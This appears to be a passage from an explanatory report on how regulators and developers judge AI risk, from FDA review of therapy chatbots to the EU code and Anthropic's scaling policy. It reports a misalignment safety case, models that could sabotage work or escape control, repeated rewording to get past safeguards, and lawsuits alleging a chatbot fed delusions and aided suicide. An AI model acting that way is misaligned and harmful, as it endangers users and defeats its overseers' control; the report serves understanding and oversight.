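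The company should first add the second detector, since the company can't show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. It should then run a trial in which clinicians read the messages, as in the Therabot trial, and compare the chatbot with whatever the participants would otherwise use. A trial of a realistic size couldn't measure a difference in deaths, but it could measure depression and whether people with suicidal thoughts reach a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

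If depression improves and people in crisis reach help at least as often as they would without the chatbot, the lead can accept the remaining risk for adults. The lead should also require an age check that works and the same limit on missed crises for every group. If the trial finds no lasting benefit, the company shouldn't release the chatbot, even if the estimated risk is 1 in a million.

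## How do regulators judge the risk in practice?

When the clinical safety lead decides about the low-mood chatbot, the company is judging its own product. Whether an outsider checks that judgement depends on the country and on what the company claims the chatbot does. In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices before sale and can refuse them. In the EU, providers assess many high-risk AI systems themselves, and public authorities step in later if they suspect a problem. NHS organisations in England write their own safety case before they start using a new system. If nobody stops a dangerous product before it hurts people, a court may judge it afterwards.

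### The FDA's test before sale

The FDA requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, as defined in 21 CFR 860.7. A device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, provided that users get adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results to a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The regulation sets no maximum risk of death, and a chatbot with a 1 in a million risk of death could still fail for lack of benefit.

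The maker must supply the evidence, and the amount depends on the route to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the maker can instead use the 510(k) route and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category through a De Novo request.

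FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, describes what affects the balance of benefits and risks for mental health software. A product for one condition is easier to judge than a product for several. A clinician is involved when a product is prescribed, but a product that people buy for themselves has to be safe without one. The agency also considers whether people can use the product correctly and, if the maker has systematically collected patients' views, how patients weigh the benefits and risks.

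The briefing paper leaves open how far the assessment should include risks that patients already have. People with depression have a higher risk of suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. If the FDA counted every suicide among users against the product, hardly any treatment for depression could pass, while counting none would make a chatbot that missed every crisis look harmless. P2, the chance that a missed crisis contributes to a death, was hard to estimate for the same reason.

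### A therapy chatbot before the committee

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for a patient with major depression. The patient is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software at home. The FDA then changed the hypothetical product step by step. The table draws on the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

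| Version | Intended users | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription therapy | Adults with diagnosed major depression who aren't in therapy | Could widen access, but with substantial risks |
| Therapy without a prescription | People who already have the diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnosis and therapy without a clinician | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably make the diagnosis |
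| The same for several conditions | People who feel sad and haven't seen a clinician | The highest risk, requiring a very high standard of evidence |
| Any version for people aged 21 or under | Children and adolescents | Much stronger evidence needed, and strong discomfort with use without a clinician |

If the maker of the low-mood chatbot claimed to treat depression, its product would not match the prescription version, which the committee viewed most favourably, because no clinician is present and many users have no diagnosis. The chatbot does not diagnose users itself, but this does little to reduce the risk, because somebody still has to rule out other causes of their symptoms.

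The committee's list of risks for the prescription version overlaps heavily with the chatbot's plan. Members worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented or unsafe advice, performance that drifts over time, and dependence. They also raised hazards that an engineer might overlook: a biased chatbot repeats its bias across every patient, commercial incentives may favour heavy use, and people with poor internet access or limited literacy may benefit less.

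According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient before they used the app, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic disorder, and to agree a plan in case the symptoms worsened. It also discussed a one-tap button to connect the patient to help, and automatic reminders of what the product is for. But a representative of the American Psychiatric Association observed that people often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Tom Maddox argued that regulators may have to limit what such software is allowed to do.

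#### Evidence, labels and monitoring

The committee wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list. By that standard, the Therabot trial would be a weak basis for approval despite its large effects, because its control group was a waiting list. Members also asked companies to exclude as few people as possible, since real patients often have several conditions. They wanted trials to measure how well people function as well as their scores on a depression questionnaire, and to report how often the product misses a safety event. Testing should begin with clinicians supervising, they said, and move to less oversight later.

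A good comparison is hard to design. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects a control product that resembles the real one in everything except the therapy. For a chatbot, this might mean a second chatbot that is equally pleasant and takes as much time but gives no treatment. The chats about hobbies in the British trial of GPT-4o came close to this.

The committee's label would state that patients are talking to AI, what the product is for, who can prescribe it, where to turn in a crisis, and what happens to patients' data. It would also warn against overuse and describe the evidence that the product works. Several members wanted the label to name the underlying model, which would let clinicians notice when a supplier replaced the model.

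After release, the maker would watch for drift and overuse, give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm, and tell the prescriber how the patient uses the product. It would also check that the product hadn't gradually taken on tasks outside its intended purpose. The low-mood chatbot has no prescriber, so its maker would need to send usage information to someone else, such as the clinicians who read sampled conversations.

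#### What the speakers disputed

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the committee that the FDA should examine drift before authorisation because the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, thought developers should continuously test their own models as they change, while the FDA audits how they do it. Jacobson's proposal is more practical for software that changes every few weeks, but it depends on honest developers and enough auditors. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up.

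Zuckerman also objected to the distinction between wellness products and medical devices, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products, though his company has an interest in that conclusion because it makes the wellness chatbot Ash.

The patient in the FDA's scenario had refused therapy, so the realistic alternative may be no treatment, and even a modest benefit matters a lot. But Zuckerman warned that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a chatbot's warning to seek it.

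### What the FDA has done since

At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices. Its briefing paper stated that none was for mental health, but the director of its device centre said only that none used generative AI for a mental health condition. The director's statement is safer to rely on because the FDA's list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism, as Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, published on a mental health app's website.

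The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by 4 September 2026, but still included no generative AI for a mental health condition (Moen, 2026, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*). The FDA does clear more conventional software. On 30 July, it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation. The maker had results from a phase 3 trial, and patients use the app alongside a clinician's care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Motivista doesn't hold open-ended conversations, so its maker could test much more of what patients would see.

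#### Chatbots that skip the usual review

However, the agency has let two AI products for depression and anxiety reach patients without authorising them. Both are in a pilot called TEMPO, which covers digital devices for some patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. MedTech Dive reports that the participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers therapy by telephone, and SonderMind, whose app supplements therapy or medication. *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that only Limbic's product of the two uses generative AI.

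The FDA has chosen not to enforce certain rules for these companies, including the one that requires authorisation before sale. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot. To enter the pilot, a device must not present what the FDA calls a "potential for serious risk" to patients' health, safety or welfare. Patients must give enhanced consent, as Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains. The companies must also collect data on real use and later apply for authorisation, according to MWE's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

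A therapy chatbot for depression can pass such a test despite the committee's warning about missed suicide risk. Limbic addresses this risk by excluding the patients most likely to come to serious harm and putting a clinician in charge of the rest. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, lists the people excluded from Limbic's product, Unpacked, including those with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes how clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

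Excluding people in crisis would greatly reduce the estimated risk of the low-mood chatbot, because they bear nearly all its risk of death. But some patients hide suicidal thoughts when they sign up, and others develop them later. The exclusion is only as effective as the screening, and patients it doesn't exclude rely on the detector and the clinicians for protection.

The published evidence on Limbic's detector is not very reassuring. In tests on 2,626 messages, it scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of risky messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about three in ten risky messages. A crisis often produces more than one such message, so the detector probably misses a smaller share of crises, and the version now in use may be better. It could still miss some, so the clinicians need to read the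 sessions as well as respond to alarms.

The evidence on the quality of the therapy is stronger. Limbic's researchers randomly assigned 227 people to a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's clinical software around it. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model, and it also scored higher than the human therapists.

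As Innolitics notes, a transcript can show that a session was competent but not whether the patient got better. The volunteers also reported no risk of harming themselves. With this evidence alone, Limbic would struggle to meet the committee's request for functional outcomes and rates of missed safety events. TEMPO lets the company collect some of that evidence from paying programmes rather than beforehand.

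#### A proposal to examine AI like a doctor

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" that resembles the way doctors qualify, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A maker would first test the product on large sets of artificial cases, then confirm the results with real users or clinicians, and keep monitoring it after release. The paper also suggests ranking products by what they do and the consequences of a mistake.

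Its most important suggestion for risk management is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could work for hazards that appear quickly and often, such as rude or unhelpful replies, but it is much less suitable for rare deaths, because the monitoring data would partly consist of deaths the product had caused or failed to prevent.

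The paper has no legal force. It contains 26 questions and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas, as FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* observes. Patients, care providers and companies responded with hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Until the agency issues guidance, a company seeking authorisation for a therapy chatbot has to work out the standard from the committee's advice and its own meetings with the FDA.

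### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives no single agency the FDA's role. Under Article 43, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or pupils, will assess their own compliance, and no outsider has to read the risk management plan before the system goes on sale. The provider checks its quality system and technical documentation, including its risk management records, against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark to indicate to buyers that the product meets EU rules.

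Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception among stand-alone systems. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have followed the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Since the standard on AI risk management is still a draft, a provider of face recognition can't yet count on being allowed to assess itself.

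The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and few outside assessors know enough about AI. The weakness is that the people who judge the residual risk work for the company that wants to sell the product. An independent reviewer inside the company can help, but the law doesn't let outsiders see the reviewer's objections before release.

Medical devices follow a different route. The lowest-risk devices need no outside assessment, but software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a higher class and needs assessment by a notified body. The X-ray software would almost certainly need this assessment, and the low-mood chatbot probably would too if its maker sold it as a treatment for depression. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the risk management file and the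 clinical evidence. It can refuse a certificate, and it continues to audit the company after the product is on sale.

Notified bodies are independent of the maker, but the maker chooses and pays them. They also rely heavily on documents. The best-known failure involved the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body was auditing its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old device law did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or test devices. The Medical Device Regulation has since made unannounced audits compulsory. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the assessor running its own simulated conversations with users in crisis on the version customers use, without telling the company when.

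### How EU authorities judge a product after release

Market surveillance authorities can investigate a product even if its provider's paperwork is complete. Under the broad test that the AI Act adopts from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose and foreseeable use. If an authority finds a high-risk system in breach of the AI Act, Article 79 allows it to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

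"Reasonable and acceptable" is too vague for officials in different EU countries to know how urgently to act. For consumer products, the European Commission has published a risk assessment method with Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The assessor describes the steps by which a particular kind of user could get hurt, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities, as in the kettle example. The severity of the injury ranges from level 1, which needs only basic first aid, to level 4, which includes death. The table combines the overall probability and the severity into a level of risk.

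| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
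| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The low-mood chatbot's hypothetical risk of death belongs in the last column. Before mitigation, it is 1 in 100,000 per user per year, on the line between medium and high. After mitigation, it is 1 in a million, on the line between low and medium. The mitigations lower the risk by about one level.

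The table uses the probability over the product's lifetime, but the chatbot's figures are for one year. If a typical user stays for three years, the risk is about 3 in 100,000 before mitigation, which is high, and 3 in a million afterwards, which is medium. A company that used yearly figures in the table could get a risk level that is too low.

The choice of user matters even more. For the 1,000 users in crisis, the yearly risk after mitigation is 1 in 10,000, on the boundary between high and serious. The method rates a product by its highest-risk injury scenario, so an assessor who wrote a separate scenario for people in crisis could class the chatbot as a serious risk, while one who considered only the average user could class it as low-risk.

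One drawback of the method is that it takes the worst scenario without adding the others to it. If the chatbot leaves 1 in 100 users slightly more depressed for a few days, that is a low risk at severity level 1, and it stays low however many such harms the chatbot causes. The table also doesn't account for the number of users. The method helps decide how urgently to deal with a dangerous product, such as a toaster, but it can't replace the judgement of overall residual risk that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems.

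A serious risk calls for rapid action and an alert to authorities in other EU countries. A lower level doesn't make the product acceptable, and authorities can still act on a medium risk, for example if a cheap change would remove it. This method would apply to the version of the chatbot meant for friendly conversation if it counts as a consumer product. Medical device authorities would deal with the version sold as a treatment.

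### Safety cases in the NHS

England's National Health Service requires the buyer as well as the manufacturer to assess the risk, which the FDA and EU procedures mostly do not. Under DCB0129, a clinical safety standard for health IT, the manufacturer keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case report, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves the report. Under a second standard, DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that will use the system does the same for its own setting.

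The second assessment can catch problems that the manufacturer can't see. For example, the manufacturer of the X-ray software may have assumed that a second doctor reads every scan. A hospital without enough radiologists would have to record that this safeguard is missing and decide whether the software is still safe there. The quality of that decision depends on whether the hospital's safety officer has the time to challenge the manufacturer's report and the authority to refuse the software.

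The example grid in the NHS guidance describes likelihood in words instead of numbers. A single death with a "very low" likelihood scores 2 out of 5, which the organisation may accept if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit. This test is easier to meet than ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), which requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The words also hide disagreement, because one clinician might call 1 in 100,000 "very low" and another might call it "low" without either having to state the number.

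The standards don't replace medical device law, and they don't cover apps that people download for themselves. If the maker of the low-mood chatbot sold it only to the public, no NHS safety officer would examine it.

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, proposed staged authorisation, in which a product would gain wider permission in steps as evidence from earlier use accumulated. This is still a proposal, but it is sensible because some hazards appear only in real use, and it would avoid an all-or-nothing decision on a new kind of product.

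The value of a staged release would depend on what a company had to show before each step. If a regulator let the low-mood chatbot start with 1,000 users, they would have about 50 conversations involving suicidal intent in a year. Even if the chatbot handled all 50 correctly, the rule of three would show only that it fails in fewer than 6% of cases, while the plan's limit is 0.2%. To show that the chatbot meets that limit, the company would need about 1,500 such conversations without a failure, which would take about 30,000 users a year to collect. A small first stage could reveal a glaring fault, but a year without a missed crisis would not justify dropping the scripted tests or the clinicians.

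### Judgement in court

General-purpose chatbots mostly reach the public without any of these reviews of their effects on mental health, but American states have begun to judge them after release, through lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or did too little to discourage them.

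OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Its reply is relevant to whether the company took care, but a product can have better protections than its competitors and still be unsafe, since the whole industry may be doing too little. OpenAI also said little about the adults in the complaints.

The states' central claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so a court could find against the company without deciding how much residual risk is acceptable. A company that discloses that its chatbot misses some crises is less exposed to a claim of deception, but it could still be sued for negligence or a defective product. OpenAI is defending more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

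Courts have access to facts that no regulator had before release, including what happened to a user and the company's internal messages. But they see the cases that went wrong and not the people the chatbot helped, so they are poorly placed to weigh its total benefit against its total harm. A ruling can compensate a family and change what companies do next, but it comes too late to prevent the death that led to the suit.

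A regulator's approval can also limit what courts may decide. Abrams warned the FDA's committee that companies might use authorisation as a shield. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Devices that enter through the 510(k) route, which involves a less thorough FDA review, get much less protection from such claims.

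### Who has to prove what

The approaches differ most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. The table shows who bears the burden of proof and what usually happens to a product when evidence is limited.

| Procedure | Who must show what | If the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | The maker must show that probable benefits outweigh probable risks | The product stays off the market |
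| FDA's TEMPO pilot | The maker must show no potential for serious risk | Patients can use it while the maker collects data |
| EU self-assessment | The provider must document that it meets the rules | The provider decides, and can sell the product |
| EU notified body | The maker must satisfy an outside assessor | No certificate, so no sale |
| EU market surveillance | The authority must have grounds to find a risk | The product usually stays on sale |
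| NHS safety standards | The manufacturer and the organisation using the system must each justify its safety | The organisation's safety officer decides |
| State lawsuit | The state must prove its claims | The company wins |

The law softens some of these tendencies. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which lets them act before the science is settled. An EU provider that assesses itself must hand over its documentation when an authority asks, and gaps in it can be a breach even if nobody has proved harm.

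Putting the burden of proof on the maker protects people from untested products, but it can also delay useful ones. If the low-mood chatbot does relieve depression, 100,000 people go without it during each year of further trials. Putting the burden on the authority avoids that delay, but it gives companies a reason not to look for harm. If a company never measures how often its chatbot misses a crisis, the authority has little evidence to act on.

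How the company describes the chatbot largely decides who has to deal with the uncertainty about P2. A company that claims to treat depression has to deal with it before selling the chatbot, because it must first persuade the FDA or a notified body. If the company claims only to offer friendly conversation, it can usually start selling straight away, and an authority or bereaved family that wants to prove the chatbot did harm then has to deal with the uncertainty.

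## How are the most capable general-purpose models judged?

The maker of the low-mood chatbot probably built it on a model from a much larger company. That company can't write a scope entry such as "adults with low mood, at home, with no clinician present", because the same model also writes tax software, translates court papers and answers questions about viruses. It also can't estimate the risk as the chatbot's maker did, because P1 × P2 depends on who talks to the system, how often and about what, and the company can't know this about products that others haven't built yet.

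The estimate is even harder to make when people try to defeat the safeguards. Someone who wants help with a weapon may try a hundred versions of the same request, whereas a user in crisis doesn't search for wording that the chatbot will miss. If, for illustration, each version had an independent 2% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. Nobody can estimate the frequency of an AI-assisted epidemic from past cases, either.

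Developers and regulators judge these models by what they can do. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a science graduate through the production of a biological weapon. The developer decides in advance which safeguards will be needed once a model has that ability. It publishes the thresholds in a safety framework, which takes the place of a risk management plan, and then reports either on each new model or, every few months, on all its models.

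If a model clearly lacks the ability to help cause a harm, assessors don't have to estimate how many people would misuse it for that purpose. But judging models by ability suits some harms much better than others. A model needs no special ability to miss a suicidal user's goodbye or keep a lonely person awake until two in the morning, and a weak model may do more of this damage than a strong one.

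### Tiers and margins in the EU code

The most detailed public rules of this kind are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

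Every provider that signs the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples.

For each of the four risks, the provider defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, and the provider must estimate when the model will reach it. For risks outside the four, the provider may use other acceptance criteria if tiers don't fit. It must always explain why meeting the criteria would make both each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

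The provider then adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model. In an invented example, a provider sets a tier at 50 of the 100 steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a new model can guide a beginner through 42 of them. In the past, the provider's testers have missed up to 6 steps because they hadn't found the best way to question the model, and improvements after release have usually added another 5. Adding both to the score gives 53, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for people getting around the safeguards.

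The code doesn't set the size of the margin or the level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level themselves but must do so in advance. Device makers also choose their own level under ISO 14971, but a notified body or the FDA often examines their choice before sale.

A provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. Before release, it also writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the decision, describe any influence that outsiders had on it, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is useful because the AI Office then knows what to watch for. For example,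 a provider might have to write that its justification would fail if somebody published a reliable way around the model's filters.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, but the AI Act lets the European Commission request a restriction or recall afterwards. The public gets a summary at most.

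### From threshold to decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets four thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Two thresholds cover models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Another applies to models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage sensitive work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last concerns the automation of research, for now only AI research.

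Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if one year brings two years' worth of AI progress, automation plausibly explains much of the speedup, and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training would grow 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold.

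Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, compares the company's models with these thresholds. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as researchers do, so a speed-up of less than twofold suggests that the models hadn't reached the threshold.

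However, the evidence for this was getting weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because the models had reached the top of its best tests. Those tests could therefore no longer measure further gains in the models' capabilities.

Anthropic had also just changed the threshold. Under the July revision, a constant or slowing overall pace of progress doesn't count, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere might never lead to that. This is reasonable, and Anthropic published the old and new wording side by side. But the change took effect a week before 15 July, the last day the assessment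 covers. By then the company must have had a fair idea of where its models stood, and fixing criteria early is supposed to help in that situation.

The part on misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is a safety case built on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment running through all of its behaviour. Another is that, if it did, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the misalignment being absent than on the safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

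#### Who decides

After assessing what risk remains, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify it. Its experts draft the document, other staff and usually some outsiders criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board and has no financial stake. At least 200 employees see the full document.

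In the plan for the low-mood chatbot, the product manager can't accept risks because a person responsible for sales shouldn't also judge safety, but Anthropic's chief executive does both. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic has gone further in practice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how the evaluator reviewed part of the February edition and saw five passages that the public version left out.

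The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, at first doubted that these publications would be useful. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. He adds that this assumes it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

#### When Anthropic would stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer commits the company to following the recommendations unilaterally.

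Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it commits to delaying such a model until its own safeguards are at least as good. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

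Judging companies by the risk they add is a problem because they can all make the same argument. If ten developers each added 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each could truthfully say that about nine-tenths of the danger would remain without it. Anthropic has partly addressed this. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must approve it, and Anthropic must publish its analysis of competitors and acknowledge the size of the total risk. In the EU, the argument shouldn't be enough, because Anthropic has signed the code, which allows it to proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable.

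By November, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can evidently pause releases voluntarily and resume them without outside approval.

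### Three state laws and no veto

California, New York and Illinois have written parts of this voluntary practice into law for the largest developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| State | What the developer must write | Who reads it | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
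| California | A framework for catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | The public; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | Nobody |
| New York | Documents largely on the Californian pattern | The public; a state oversight office receives incident reports | Nobody |
| Illinois | A disclosure statement, then a framework like California's | The public; the state receives the disclosure statement | Nobody |

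The developer sets its own thresholds in all three states. A company that published a very lax threshold and kept to it would have followed its own framework, while a state could penalise a more cautious rival for missing its own stricter one. This gives companies some reason to promise less.

The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2023 rule that prescribed particular tests would probably be useless now, since Anthropic no longer learns much even from its recent tests. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and hold them to what they wrote. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because stronger measures had seemed politically impossible, and that transparency laws and similar measures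 were "not enough".

### Fifty people in one incident

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

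If a general-purpose assistant had 100 million users and the same risk of death as the low-mood chatbot before mitigation, 1 in 100,000 per user per year, there would be 1,000 deaths a year. Each death would be a separate event, far below the threshold of 50, so the developer wouldn't have to cover them in its framework.

Even a cluster of deaths would probably fall outside the definition. If bad medical advice from a faulty update led 60 people to stop taking their medicines over one weekend and all of them died, a developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents. If a court treated them as one, the advice would still not involve a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape by the model. Depression, lost sleep and dependence are even less likely to count, and the $1 billion threshold covers property damage, not the cost of treating people.

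One argument for drawing the line this way is that smaller harms have other remedies. A family can sue over one death, and California has a separate law on companion chatbots and suicide, but no lawsuit can make up for an engineered epidemic. Another is that a framework covering every kind of harm might draw attention away from the few pages on biological weapons. Anthropic sets its own line higher, at the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and covers the risks that meet California's definition in separate documents. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths as an example of the harm covered by the first version of its policy.

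The objection is that attention and money go to whatever is defined as a risk. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that companies present risk as an objective property of a model, when people have chosen what to name and measure. They write that warnings about future catastrophes have crowded out the question of what AI is doing to people and their rights now. A developer can have an excellent framework and still not know how often its model misses hints that a user is suicidal, so the maker of the low-mood chatbot would have to find that out for itself.

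#### What the EU code does with mental health

The EU code gives more attention to such harm, but a provider could still leave it out. The legal definition of systemic risk includes actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, and the code lists "public mental health" among the examples that providers must draw on when they look for risks. The code also suggests surveys and interviews about a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. If a provider finds that its model poses a systemic risk to mental health, it must set acceptance criteria for that risk and meet them before release.

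A provider may not conclude that users' dependence on its model is a systemic risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the provider could argue that much simpler companion apps also make people dependent. But advanced models may be more persuasive and reach far more people, and the code treats growth with capability and reach as features that contribute to systemic risk. Both readings are plausible, so much depends on what the AI Office accepts. The compulsory category of manipulation doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and a chatbot could harm a lonely user without acting strategically.

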